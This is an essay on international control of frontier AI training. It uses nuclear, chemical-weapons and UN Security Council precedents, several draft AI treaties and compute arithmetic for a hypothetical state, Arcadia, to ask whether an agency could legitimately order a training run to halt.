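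The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council called on the country to comply. China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal postponed the special inspection until much of the reactor project was complete, and the inspection never took place. In 2002 the deal collapsed and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

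The inspectors did their job well, finding reason to doubt North Korea's declaration within months. Their demand for access failed because no government able to enforce it would accept the likely consequences. Offering fuel and reactors achieved more than demanding access had, securing a plutonium freeze that lasted eight years, although North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment by the end of that period.

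### Iran after the bombing

The Security Council went further with Iran and imposed sanctions. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). A 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers suspended the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually abandoned the deal's limits.

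On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the agency has had no access to key facilities since then, and that a new war beginning on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear sites.

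Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. That is enough for ten weapons if enriched further. In November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, admitted that he could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) adds that inspectors were visiting only the power station at Bushehr.

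The Board's demands have had little effect. In June 2026 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its uranium and let inspectors verify the figures (News, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks*, 2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new sanctions.

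The negotiators of the 2015 deal had foreseen this and designed a way round the veto, known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) dates the return of the sanctions to 27 September. They include a freeze on Iranian assets abroad and a ban on arms deals.

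Russia and China could not veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran through snapback, but snapback could not make them help enforce the sanctions. They deny that the procedure was valid and say the sanctions expired in October 2025. In September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who monitor the sanctions. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the Security Council's sanctions committee had no chair and could not do any work.

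Iran blames its attackers for the loss of inspections. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state television's Press TV, reports the Iranian ambassador's complaint that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. Iran's nuclear chief says the IAEA cannot demand access to sites under attack or threat unless it condemns the strikes, according to UA.News' *Iran sets condition for IAEA inspections of nuclear sites*. In Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, the foreign minister complains that the 2025 finding of non-compliance gave political cover to an attack that came within a day.

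None of this rebuts the finding that Iran had failed for years before the attacks to provide explanations. Grossi calls access Iran's legal obligation, and the attacks did not cancel it. But Iran can fairly object that a state gives up some secrecy when it admits inspectors, and that Iran's inspected plants had no protection from attack. Governments would have the same worry about inspections of AI data centres, because a rival could use the inspectors' reports to choose which ones to strike.

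Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that Iranian lawmakers have also drafted a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Grossi thinks leaving would be unwise but accepts that it is a sovereign decision.

### An inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 parties include all five permanent members of the Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely inspects the sites that member states declare. In principle, it can also carry out challenge inspections, which are harder for a government to stop than any IAEA inspection.

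Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, including a military base. It sends the request to the organisation's director-general and its Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the Council's members, or 31, vote within twelve hours to stop it. They may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision.

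The accused state has no right to refuse. It gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and it must let them into the disputed area within 108 hours of their arrival. Its officials may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and limit which rooms the inspectors enter, but the state must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what they have hidden is innocent.

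By 2025 no government had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Accusers may fear revealing their intelligence sources, finding nothing, or prompting a request in return. They have also found gentler methods. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify the nerve agent rather than request an inspection in Russia. The threat of an inspection may deter cheating, but it did not deter Syria, whose air force OPCW investigators have blamed for several chemical attacks after the country joined the convention in 2013.

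A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention if it may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. If another government requested an inspection of an American site, the president could still allow it, but refusing on national security grounds would violate the treaty.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical regimes the strongest precedents for AI rules with enforceable commitments and technical inspections. They are good precedents for inspection but much weaker ones for a halt order, because neither regime can shut a plant against a government's will, and the chemical inspectors have never used their strongest power, the challenge inspection.

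### What the Security Council can order

Both organisations can refer a defiant state to the Security Council. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Before using its coercive powers, the Council must determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression exists. Article 40 lets it call for provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications, and Article 42 allows military action.

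A Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Under the Charter, governments were to place troops at the Council's disposal, but they never made the necessary agreements. The Council therefore authorises willing states to fight and has limited control over how they do it.

The UN's most intrusive inspections took place in Iraq, which had just lost the 1991 war over Kuwait. Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles as a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere, and they supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. Iraq obstructed them and concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995. The inspectors left in 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes.

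Inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, but a few months later the United States and Britain invaded, claiming that Iraq still had banned weapons. They found no stockpiles. Coercive inspection had worked better than the invaders believed, though imposing it had required Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and years of punishing sanctions.

### Resolution 1540: a law for every state

Chapter VII decisions usually address a particular crisis, but on 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council used one to set general rules for every state. It acted soon after investigators exposed the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously, requires states to ban non-state groups from making or trafficking nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control related materials and their export.

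The resolution has no end date, and it binds countries that never joined the weapons treaties. India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the debate before the vote, Pakistan, then a Council member, objected that fifteen states should not legislate for the world. Pakistan voted in favour after the sponsors changed the draft.

Pakistan's objection is serious. States joined the UN knowing that the Council could respond to emergencies, but a permanent duty to pass laws is very different. The Council's defenders can answer that terrorists with nuclear weapons would threaten the peace, and that a treaty would not have bound governments that declined to sign it. These are good reasons to act quickly, but weaker reasons to make the rule permanent without wider agreement.

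States accepted the resolution partly because it requires little of them. They must have "appropriate effective" laws, but each government decides what those are. The oversight committee collects reports and arranges help, but it cannot punish anyone. Almost every government also opposes terrorists acquiring such weapons. A similar rule about companies' training runs would meet more resistance, because governments often want those companies to succeed.

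### Libya and the limits of a mandate

In March 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's forces were approaching the rebel city of Benghazi. The UN Security Council passed Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution imposed a no-fly zone and authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Bombing began two days later, and NATO soon took command. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

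South Africa, which had voted for the 2011 Security Council resolution on Libya, joined Russia and China in complaining that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians to overthrow a government. NATO had kept bombing Gaddafi's forces well after the immediate danger to Benghazi had passed, and France had supplied the rebels with weapons. The intervening governments replied that civilians would remain in danger while Gaddafi's forces could attack them. The resolution's wording allows this view, but the view would make almost any war aim a form of civilian protection. In 2016 the British House of Commons' foreign affairs committee concluded that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change.

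The Libya mandate had no expiry date. To end it early, the Council would have needed a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed. A government that abstained in March therefore had no way to stop the operation if it changed its mind in June. Russia and China cited Libya when they blocked action against Syria later that year. An international body that authorises force needs a way to stop the operation, because otherwise states that doubt its intentions have good reason to block it from the outset.

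### Have strong states ever submitted?

Strong states have accepted inspections, some of them very intrusive. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. Both destroyed them under international inspection, Russia finishing in 2017 and the United States in 2023. For thirteen years under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived outside a factory in the Soviet town of Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah.

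Conditions favoured these arrangements. Each country got similar access to the other's sites or weapons, and each had agreed beforehand what it would give up. The missile inspectors worked for the rival government, so neither country had to trust an international majority. Nobody could add a prohibition later without each country's consent.

No permanent member of the Security Council has accepted comparable coercion. The Council has never imposed sanctions on any of the five, and each can veto an attempt to do so. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, are both permanent members. A halt order that relied on the Council for enforcement might stop a run in Arcadia, but not one in the United States or China without that government's consent.

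## What powers would an international AI agency have?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, would put the United States and China in charge of stopping dangerous training runs. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The institute's researchers consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they would keep the ban until such systems can be made safely, possibly for decades. They admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist yet.

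### Two governments in charge

The draft sets up an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council begins with the United States and China as members, may admit others, and acts only by consensus. The technical body tracks chips, reviews training runs and classifies research from day to day. The Council appoints the technical body's director-general for four years and can recall them at any time. Either the United States or China can veto the technical body's decisions.

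The other parties have no vote on the Council. They may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect for everyone once the Council's members agree. The institute defends this by arguing that power over the agreement should match power over AI, and that two governments can respond faster than a hundred.

The director-general can also lower a compute threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the new limit lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A run that was lawful when Arcadia's company started it could therefore become unlawful overnight, without a vote of members. Under an ordinary treaty, Arcadia might have lost such a vote, but the members would have held one before the limit changed.

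### Limits on training

Under the draft, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need both approval and monitoring, and larger runs are banned. Post-training has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, mainly because between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them are free to download. Nobody can recall those models, but the limit would stop people from improving them much. The technical body can make exceptions, including above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

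To get approval for a training run, a government must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The draft doesn't say what grounds an inspector needs for refusing, so either country could block a competitor's run on the pretext of caution.

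### Arcadia's run in numbers

Four quantities determine the size of a training run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose Arcadia's company has 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft uses as its standard. At 40 per cent utilisation, one day of training comes to

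1,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²² FLOP

The run passes the 10²² monitoring threshold after seven hours. Pre-training uses 9 × 10²³ and takes about 26 days. The run crosses the 10²⁴ limit a little over 29 days in and finishes after 35 days, at 1.2 × 10²⁴.

Arcadia's earlier defence, that only pre-training counts, would probably fail under this draft. The post-training phase alone used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times the separate limit for post-training. The company might reply that the commentary describes this limit as meant for models older than the agreement, but Arcadia would have ratified Article IV itself, which covers "any post-training run" above the limit. Splitting the work leaves more room for argument. The articles limit each run, while the commentary refers to the total compute used to train an AI, so a company could divide its post-training into four smaller runs and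 claim that each was legal.

The result also depends on utilisation. At 30 per cent, the same chips running for the same 35 days perform only 9 × 10²³ operations, which is below the limit. An inspector who knew only how many chips Arcadia had and how long they had been running couldn't tell whether the run exceeded the limit. The draft therefore calls for the code and access to saved copies of the model, and lets the technical body rerun part of the work to check whether the company described it honestly.

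Switching to a less precise number format doesn't help the company. H100 chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full.

### Registering chips and restricting research

Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even at 50 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers. The government would also have to keep a register of each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected, and update it at least every 90 days. Companies could still own their chips, but moving them would require fourteen days' notice and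 the technical body's approval.

The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is easier than finding existing chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The institute thinks intelligence services could probably locate an existing site with 10,000 H100s, but it is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects real difficulty below 100. A government that wanted to hide Arcadia's cluster of 1,000 might therefore succeed for a while.

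Limits on computation weaken as training methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued for four years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on faster AI chips. It allows research on particular applications, such as drug discovery.

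Governments would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, publish or teach it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and the technical body could keep track of where specialists work. The institute calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but thinks a limit on computation alone would fail, which is hard to dispute if the estimate of a threefold yearly improvement is roughly right. But the agency would then have power over people as well as machines, and banned research is much harder to detect than a banned data centre.

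### From suspicion to a halt order

Suppose another government suspects that Arcadia is running an undeclared cluster. The tip might come from satellite images, unusual power consumption or an employee, since parties must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The procedure is as follows:

1. The suspicious government notifies Arcadia, the Council and the director-general. Arcadia has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself.
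2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the government can ask for a challenge inspection. The United States and China must both agree to it.
3. Arcadia must open the site within 24 hours. The inspectors must be acceptable to both Arcadia and its accuser, and no country has to admit more than twenty challenge inspections a year.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make Arcadia give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions".

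The process is shorter for a run that the technical body already monitors. If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the body can order a pause and keep it in force until it considers the run safe. This is a full halt order, but either the United States or China can veto it.

Some halts would not require evidence of danger or wrongdoing. If the technical body decides that its methods cannot show what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off. Arcadia would therefore have to prove its innocence, even when inspectors lacked the tools to confirm it. The draft also envisages mechanisms built into the chips that would let the Council disable them remotely.

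Protective actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A government may take them without asking the Council first if it has credible evidence that someone inside or outside the treaty is trying to build superintelligence. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, the government must first try milder measures such as sanctions. The government must publicly explain its action, which the Council reviews afterwards, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if the action met the conditions.

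The definition of superintelligence broadens this power. The draft presumes that any unauthorised run over the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. If Arcadia's company were building a model for cancer research without an exemption, evidence of the run would also count as evidence of an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity. A strike would still have to be proportionate, but the government deciding whether to strike would be the first to judge that.

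The procedure may also be too slow for large clusters. With 1,000 chips, Arcadia needs 29 days to cross the limit, and the Council could have inspectors on site in about a week if it acted at once. With 10,000 chips, the run crosses the limit in less than three days, before Arcadia's explanation is due. For large clusters, the agency would have to rely on prior approval and on monitors already in the building. If those failed, the remaining option would be emergency action by a single government.

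The draft also treats its two leading members differently from everyone else. An accused state cannot block a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the draft would require American consent to inspect an American site. The institute answers that the two countries would each keep their own intelligence operation and receive everything the technical body learns. China might then find out that the United States was cheating, but the agency would have no means to stop the cheating.

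### A version without the veto

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same three thresholds and much of the same wording, but differs in who decides. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every party has one vote. The conference would elect ten members of a fifteen-seat council for two-year terms, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other five seats.

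None of the five has a veto. The council approves challenge inspections by majority, so its other members could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over that government's objection. Approval of training runs is also easier to obtain, because a run is permitted if the agency does not respond within 30 days or give notice that it is extending the deadline. The agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, whereas under the institute's draft the United States and China receive this information in every case.

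Arcadia would have good reason to prefer the book-site treaty, which would give it a vote in the conference and a chance of a seat on the council, and would not automatically reveal its company's plans to its rivals. The United States and China have equally good reason to prefer the other treaty. Both already accept inspections they cannot veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the book-site treaty would also let an agency pause their companies' training runs, and it offers them little in return except safety from superintelligence.

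### Two less drastic designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a conditional treaty. Models above a compute threshold would need close oversight, but exceeding the threshold would not be a violation. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

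Under a conditional treaty, Arcadia's run could continue for as long as the audits went well. This is an advantage over a fixed ban, which would stop many harmless models to catch a dangerous one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so an audit might detect the danger too late. Auditors are more likely to notice dangerous abilities in time if those abilities appear gradually during training. The conditional treaty also requires someone to decide what counts as unacceptable, which is harder to settle in advance than a limit on the number of operations. Safety institutes have no police either, so a pause would depend on each government's willingness to enforce it at home.

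In a 2025 paper, AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on the nuclear regime. Governments would regulate their own AI companies, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor those national systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear safeguards. To put pressure on states, a Secure Chips Agreement would bar any state without a regulatory system certified by the agency from importing advanced chips.

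Belfield's agency would assess Arcadia's regulator rather than the training run. If the agency withdrew certification, Arcadia could no longer get new chips, but the 1,000 chips it already owned would keep working and could finish the run in 35 days. AI chips typically last only a few years, so losing access to new ones would eventually harm Arcadia. It would do less harm to a country that makes its own chips, and China has an emerging domestic chip industry.

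| Proposal | Trigger | Power | Decision-maker | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | A run above 10²⁴ FLOP, warning signs in a smaller monitored run, or chips whose use nobody can verify | License, inspect, pause, switch off chips | United States and China, by consensus and each with a veto | Loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage or force by member states |
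| Book-site draft | A run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or warning signs in a smaller monitored run | License, inspect, pause | Majority of a fifteen-state council | Protective actions by member states |
| Conditional treaty | An audit that finds unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | Audit, pause | Network of government safety institutes | Each government's own law |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | A state without certified regulation | Monitor and certify national systems | The agency | No imports of advanced chips |

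### Where governments stand

No government has formally proposed an agency that could order a training run to stop. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. China presented it as a forum for coordinating rules and widening access to AI, especially in developing countries. The proposal did not include inspectors or any power over training.

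The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a more ambitious appeal on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. On the day of publication, it had 22 signatories from twenty states and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were represented, but the United States and China were not. Other leaders could still sign.

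The signatories committed only to calling on others to join them in considering an institution. Even the institution they describe would have much weaker powers than any agency in the table. It could call a meeting about Arcadia's model but could not stop the run. Verification is the closest the text comes to inspection, but the word "enable" leaves open whether the institution would send its own inspectors or help national ones.

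The United States rejected the idea on 23 September, the day the Security Council met to discuss AI. A year earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had already told the Council that his government opposed centralised control of AI by international bodies.

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty participants for talks that ended in the Paris Call. Official copies differ on which governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and notes that the list is still being updated. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine. According to ABC Color's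 *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the American treasury secretary took part in the talks, but neither official list includes the United States.

The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian copy omits the word.

The Paris Call commits governments, researchers and developers to building a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and publishing the findings that are not sensitive. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, promise to disclose known risks and to install mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training. The text is much more tentative about international institutions. The signatories recognise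 the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but do not commit to setting one up.

The promise about shutdown mechanisms is the most relevant to Arcadia, because a run could then be stopped quickly. But the company would control the switch. The declaration puts safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, so no foreign official could order the company to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth. The group is right about halt orders. The common evaluations could still matter, because the declaration asks a network of government institutes to help with them, and that network is the successor to the one that the conditional treaty would put in charge of audits.

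The United States and China have been holding their own talks on AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November, when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, but the talks had not produced an agency by December.

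The Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists hotlines between the two governments among the first steps towards its proposed treaty. The incident channel is one such step. It may help in a crisis by letting one government warn the other about a dangerous training run, but the government that receives the warning still decides whether the run continues.

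## Is the consent of states necessary, and is it enough?

On the consent view, an international body gets its authority from the governments that sign its treaty. Arcadia must obey the agency's halt order if it joined a treaty that provides for one, and has no duty to obey one if it did not. The view holds that a state's agreement is both necessary and sufficient for a body to bind that state, but someone can accept that agreement is necessary and deny that it is enough.

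### The case for consent

The most familiar argument for requiring consent is based on self-determination, a people's right to run its own affairs and make its own mistakes. If other countries could write rules for Arcadia without its government's agreement, Arcadians would live under laws made by people they cannot vote out.

Consent also protects states that have little else to bargain with. Tuvalu has about ten thousand people and no army, but it can decline to sign a treaty, and its refusal has the same legal weight as an American one. The law professor Andrew Guzman concedes in *Against Consent* (2012) that if every affected state has to agree to a rule, no group can use the rule to enrich itself at another's expense. He also grants that unanimous agreement is the best possible evidence that a rule does good overall.

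Finally, consent lets a state know its duties. Arcadia's ministers can look up which treaties their country has ratified and when. If their duties depended on which body would produce the best results, they would have to settle a dispute about AI risk before they knew which body to obey.

### What Articles 34 and 52 protect

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, makes much of this law. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 adds that the state must accept any duties expressly and in writing. If a group of countries banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, Arcadia could stay out and train a larger model without breaching their treaty. Under Article 38, however, a treaty's rule can still bind outside states if it becomes customary international law.

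Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if someone obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. In March 1939 Czechoslovakia's president, Emil Hácha, signed away his country's independence after German leaders threatened to bomb Prague. Such an agreement would be void under the modern rule.

Article 52 does not cover economic pressure. A group of mostly developing countries wanted it to at the conference that drafted the convention, but the delegates left the article unchanged and condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. So a country could treat its membership of an AI treaty as void if it joined under an unlawful threat to bomb its data centres, but not if it joined because the members had threatened to stop selling it chips.

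### Whose consent is it?

Suppose a general seizes power in Arcadia and signs an AI treaty in return for foreign aid. Arcadians later overthrow him and elect a government that wants to train the model. The law treats the general's signature as Arcadia's. Even if he broke the country's rules on making treaties, Article 46 of the convention lets his successors use that violation to invalidate Arcadia's consent only if it was obvious to other states and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

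Guzman calls unrepresentative government a serious problem for international law, but thinks the system has to accept governments as they are unless it is willing to inquire into how they work. There is a good practical reason for this. The United States could not have made arms control treaties with the Soviet Union if a communist government's consent had been invalid, and the treaties made both countries safer. But this argument rests on the treaties' results, since nobody had asked the Soviet people for their consent. If the new Arcadian government should keep the general's promise, it is probably because other countries relied on that promise and gave up something in return, rather than because Arcadia agreed to it.

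### Agreement when refusal is ruinous

During the Uruguay Round trade talks (1986–1994), rich countries, which produced most inventions, wanted stronger international protection for patents and copyrights. Poorer countries gained from cheap access to those inventions. Earlier attempts at a deal had failed for lack of consent. Negotiators then made the new rules, known as TRIPs, a condition of joining the World Trade Organization, and developing countries accepted them.

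Guzman gives two accounts of what happened. In the first, developing countries accepted stronger patents in exchange for better access to rich countries' markets, and both groups gained. In the second, the new organisation was going to replace the old trading system, so a country had to accept the patent rules or lose its place in world trade. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane take the second view. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), they call the poor countries' consent "merely nominal" because the alternatives were so unattractive.

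Which of the two accounts is right depends on what happens to a state that refuses. The proposal was an offer, however one-sided, if the state keeps what it had, and a threat if the proposers take away something it was entitled to keep. The Uruguay Round seems closer to a threat, at least for small economies that could not have built a rival trading system. But this test requires a prior view of what each state was entitled to, which cannot be derived from consent.

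The same difficulty arises for the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposed, which would bar uncertified states from importing advanced chips. Arcadia buys its chips abroad and would lose its supply if it refused to join. Whether it would be joining freely depends on whether it already had any claim to those chips. *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2014) quotes the lawyer Joseph Weiler's comparison with upgrading a computer's operating system. The user clicks to accept the terms, but has nobody to negotiate with and can hardly do without the computer.

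### Old consent and new decisions

A state's consent can also become outdated. A government agrees to a treaty with the risks of the time in mind, but the organisation the treaty creates may still be giving orders decades later. Guzman points out that any body with a permanent staff has some freedom to depart from what its founders wanted. It can pursue its own goals as long as it does not provoke its members into collectively correcting it.

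An AI agency would find it unusually hard to rely on consent that a state gave years earlier. Suppose Arcadia accepts a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the computation needed for a given level of ability then falls to a third each year, the estimate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses. To keep the same abilities out of reach after four years, the agency would have to divide the limit by 3⁴, or 81, which leaves about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Arcadia's 1,000 chips take 29 days to reach the original limit and would reach the new one in under nine hours. The agency could argue that it was enforcing the policy Arcadia had agreed to, and Arcadia could reply that it had agreed only to a specific limit. Both arguments would have some merit.

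So a government's signature is not enough by itself to make an override legitimate. It counts significantly in the override's favor if the government could have refused without ruinous consequences and could foresee roughly what it was accepting.

### One state can block the rest

Guzman disputes the other claim, that consent is necessary. His main complaint is that requiring it protects the status quo, whatever it is. In his example, an industrial country pollutes its neighbour. To add illustrative figures, suppose tougher rules would cost the polluter 4 billion dollars a year and save the neighbour 10 billion. The two countries together would gain 6 billion, but the polluter would lose and can refuse consent.

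Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. It is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if the losers get no compensation. The pollution rules are only a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, so requiring consent blocks them. The neighbour could pay the polluter, say, 5 billion to agree, which would leave both better off. That may work between two countries, but when there are many, each has to learn what the others want and would accept, and the bargaining can cost more than the deal is worth. Twenty-three states negotiated the first postwar trade agreement. By 2012 the World Trade Organization had 153 members, and their latest round of talks had gone on for more than ten years without agreement.

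Unanimity quickly becomes harder to reach as the number of states grows. If each state independently has a 0.9 probability of agreeing, the probability that all *n* states agree is 0.9ⁿ. That is about 35 per cent for ten states and about one in 680 million for the UN's 193 members. Even if each state were 99 per cent likely to agree, all 193 would do so only about 14 per cent of the time.

But governments do not decide independently. If they all reacted to the same event, such as a frightening AI disaster, they might all agree or all refuse, and the probability of unanimous agreement would be 90 per cent however many there were. Allies also copy one another. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has nearly 200 parties, which would be almost impossible if the simple calculation were right. The protocol encouraged countries to join by restricting its parties' trade with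 outsiders in the banned chemicals, so staying out became more costly as others joined.

Assuming that states decide independently also ignores a problem that makes agreement harder. The last state to sign knows that all the others are waiting, so it can demand a payment even if it likes the treaty. The calculation also assumes a fixed text, but negotiators revise the text until reluctant states can accept it. This makes agreement more likely but can leave the treaty with little substance.

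An AI treaty might not need 193 signatures to be useful, since few countries could train the most advanced models. If only the United States and China had to agree, each with a probability of 0.9, both would agree 81 per cent of the time. But 0.9 would be far too optimistic for the two countries with the most to lose from a ban.

### What Guzman would put in its place

Defenders of consent argue that states will ignore rules they never accepted. Guzman answers that states also ignore many rules they did accept, and that a rule can do good without perfect compliance. Armies commit war crimes in almost every major war, yet the prohibition is worth having if they commit fewer because of it. He also denies that a rule's legitimacy depends on unanimity. A country that required every legislator to agree before passing a law would give small groups far too much power, and most people would call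 that undemocratic.

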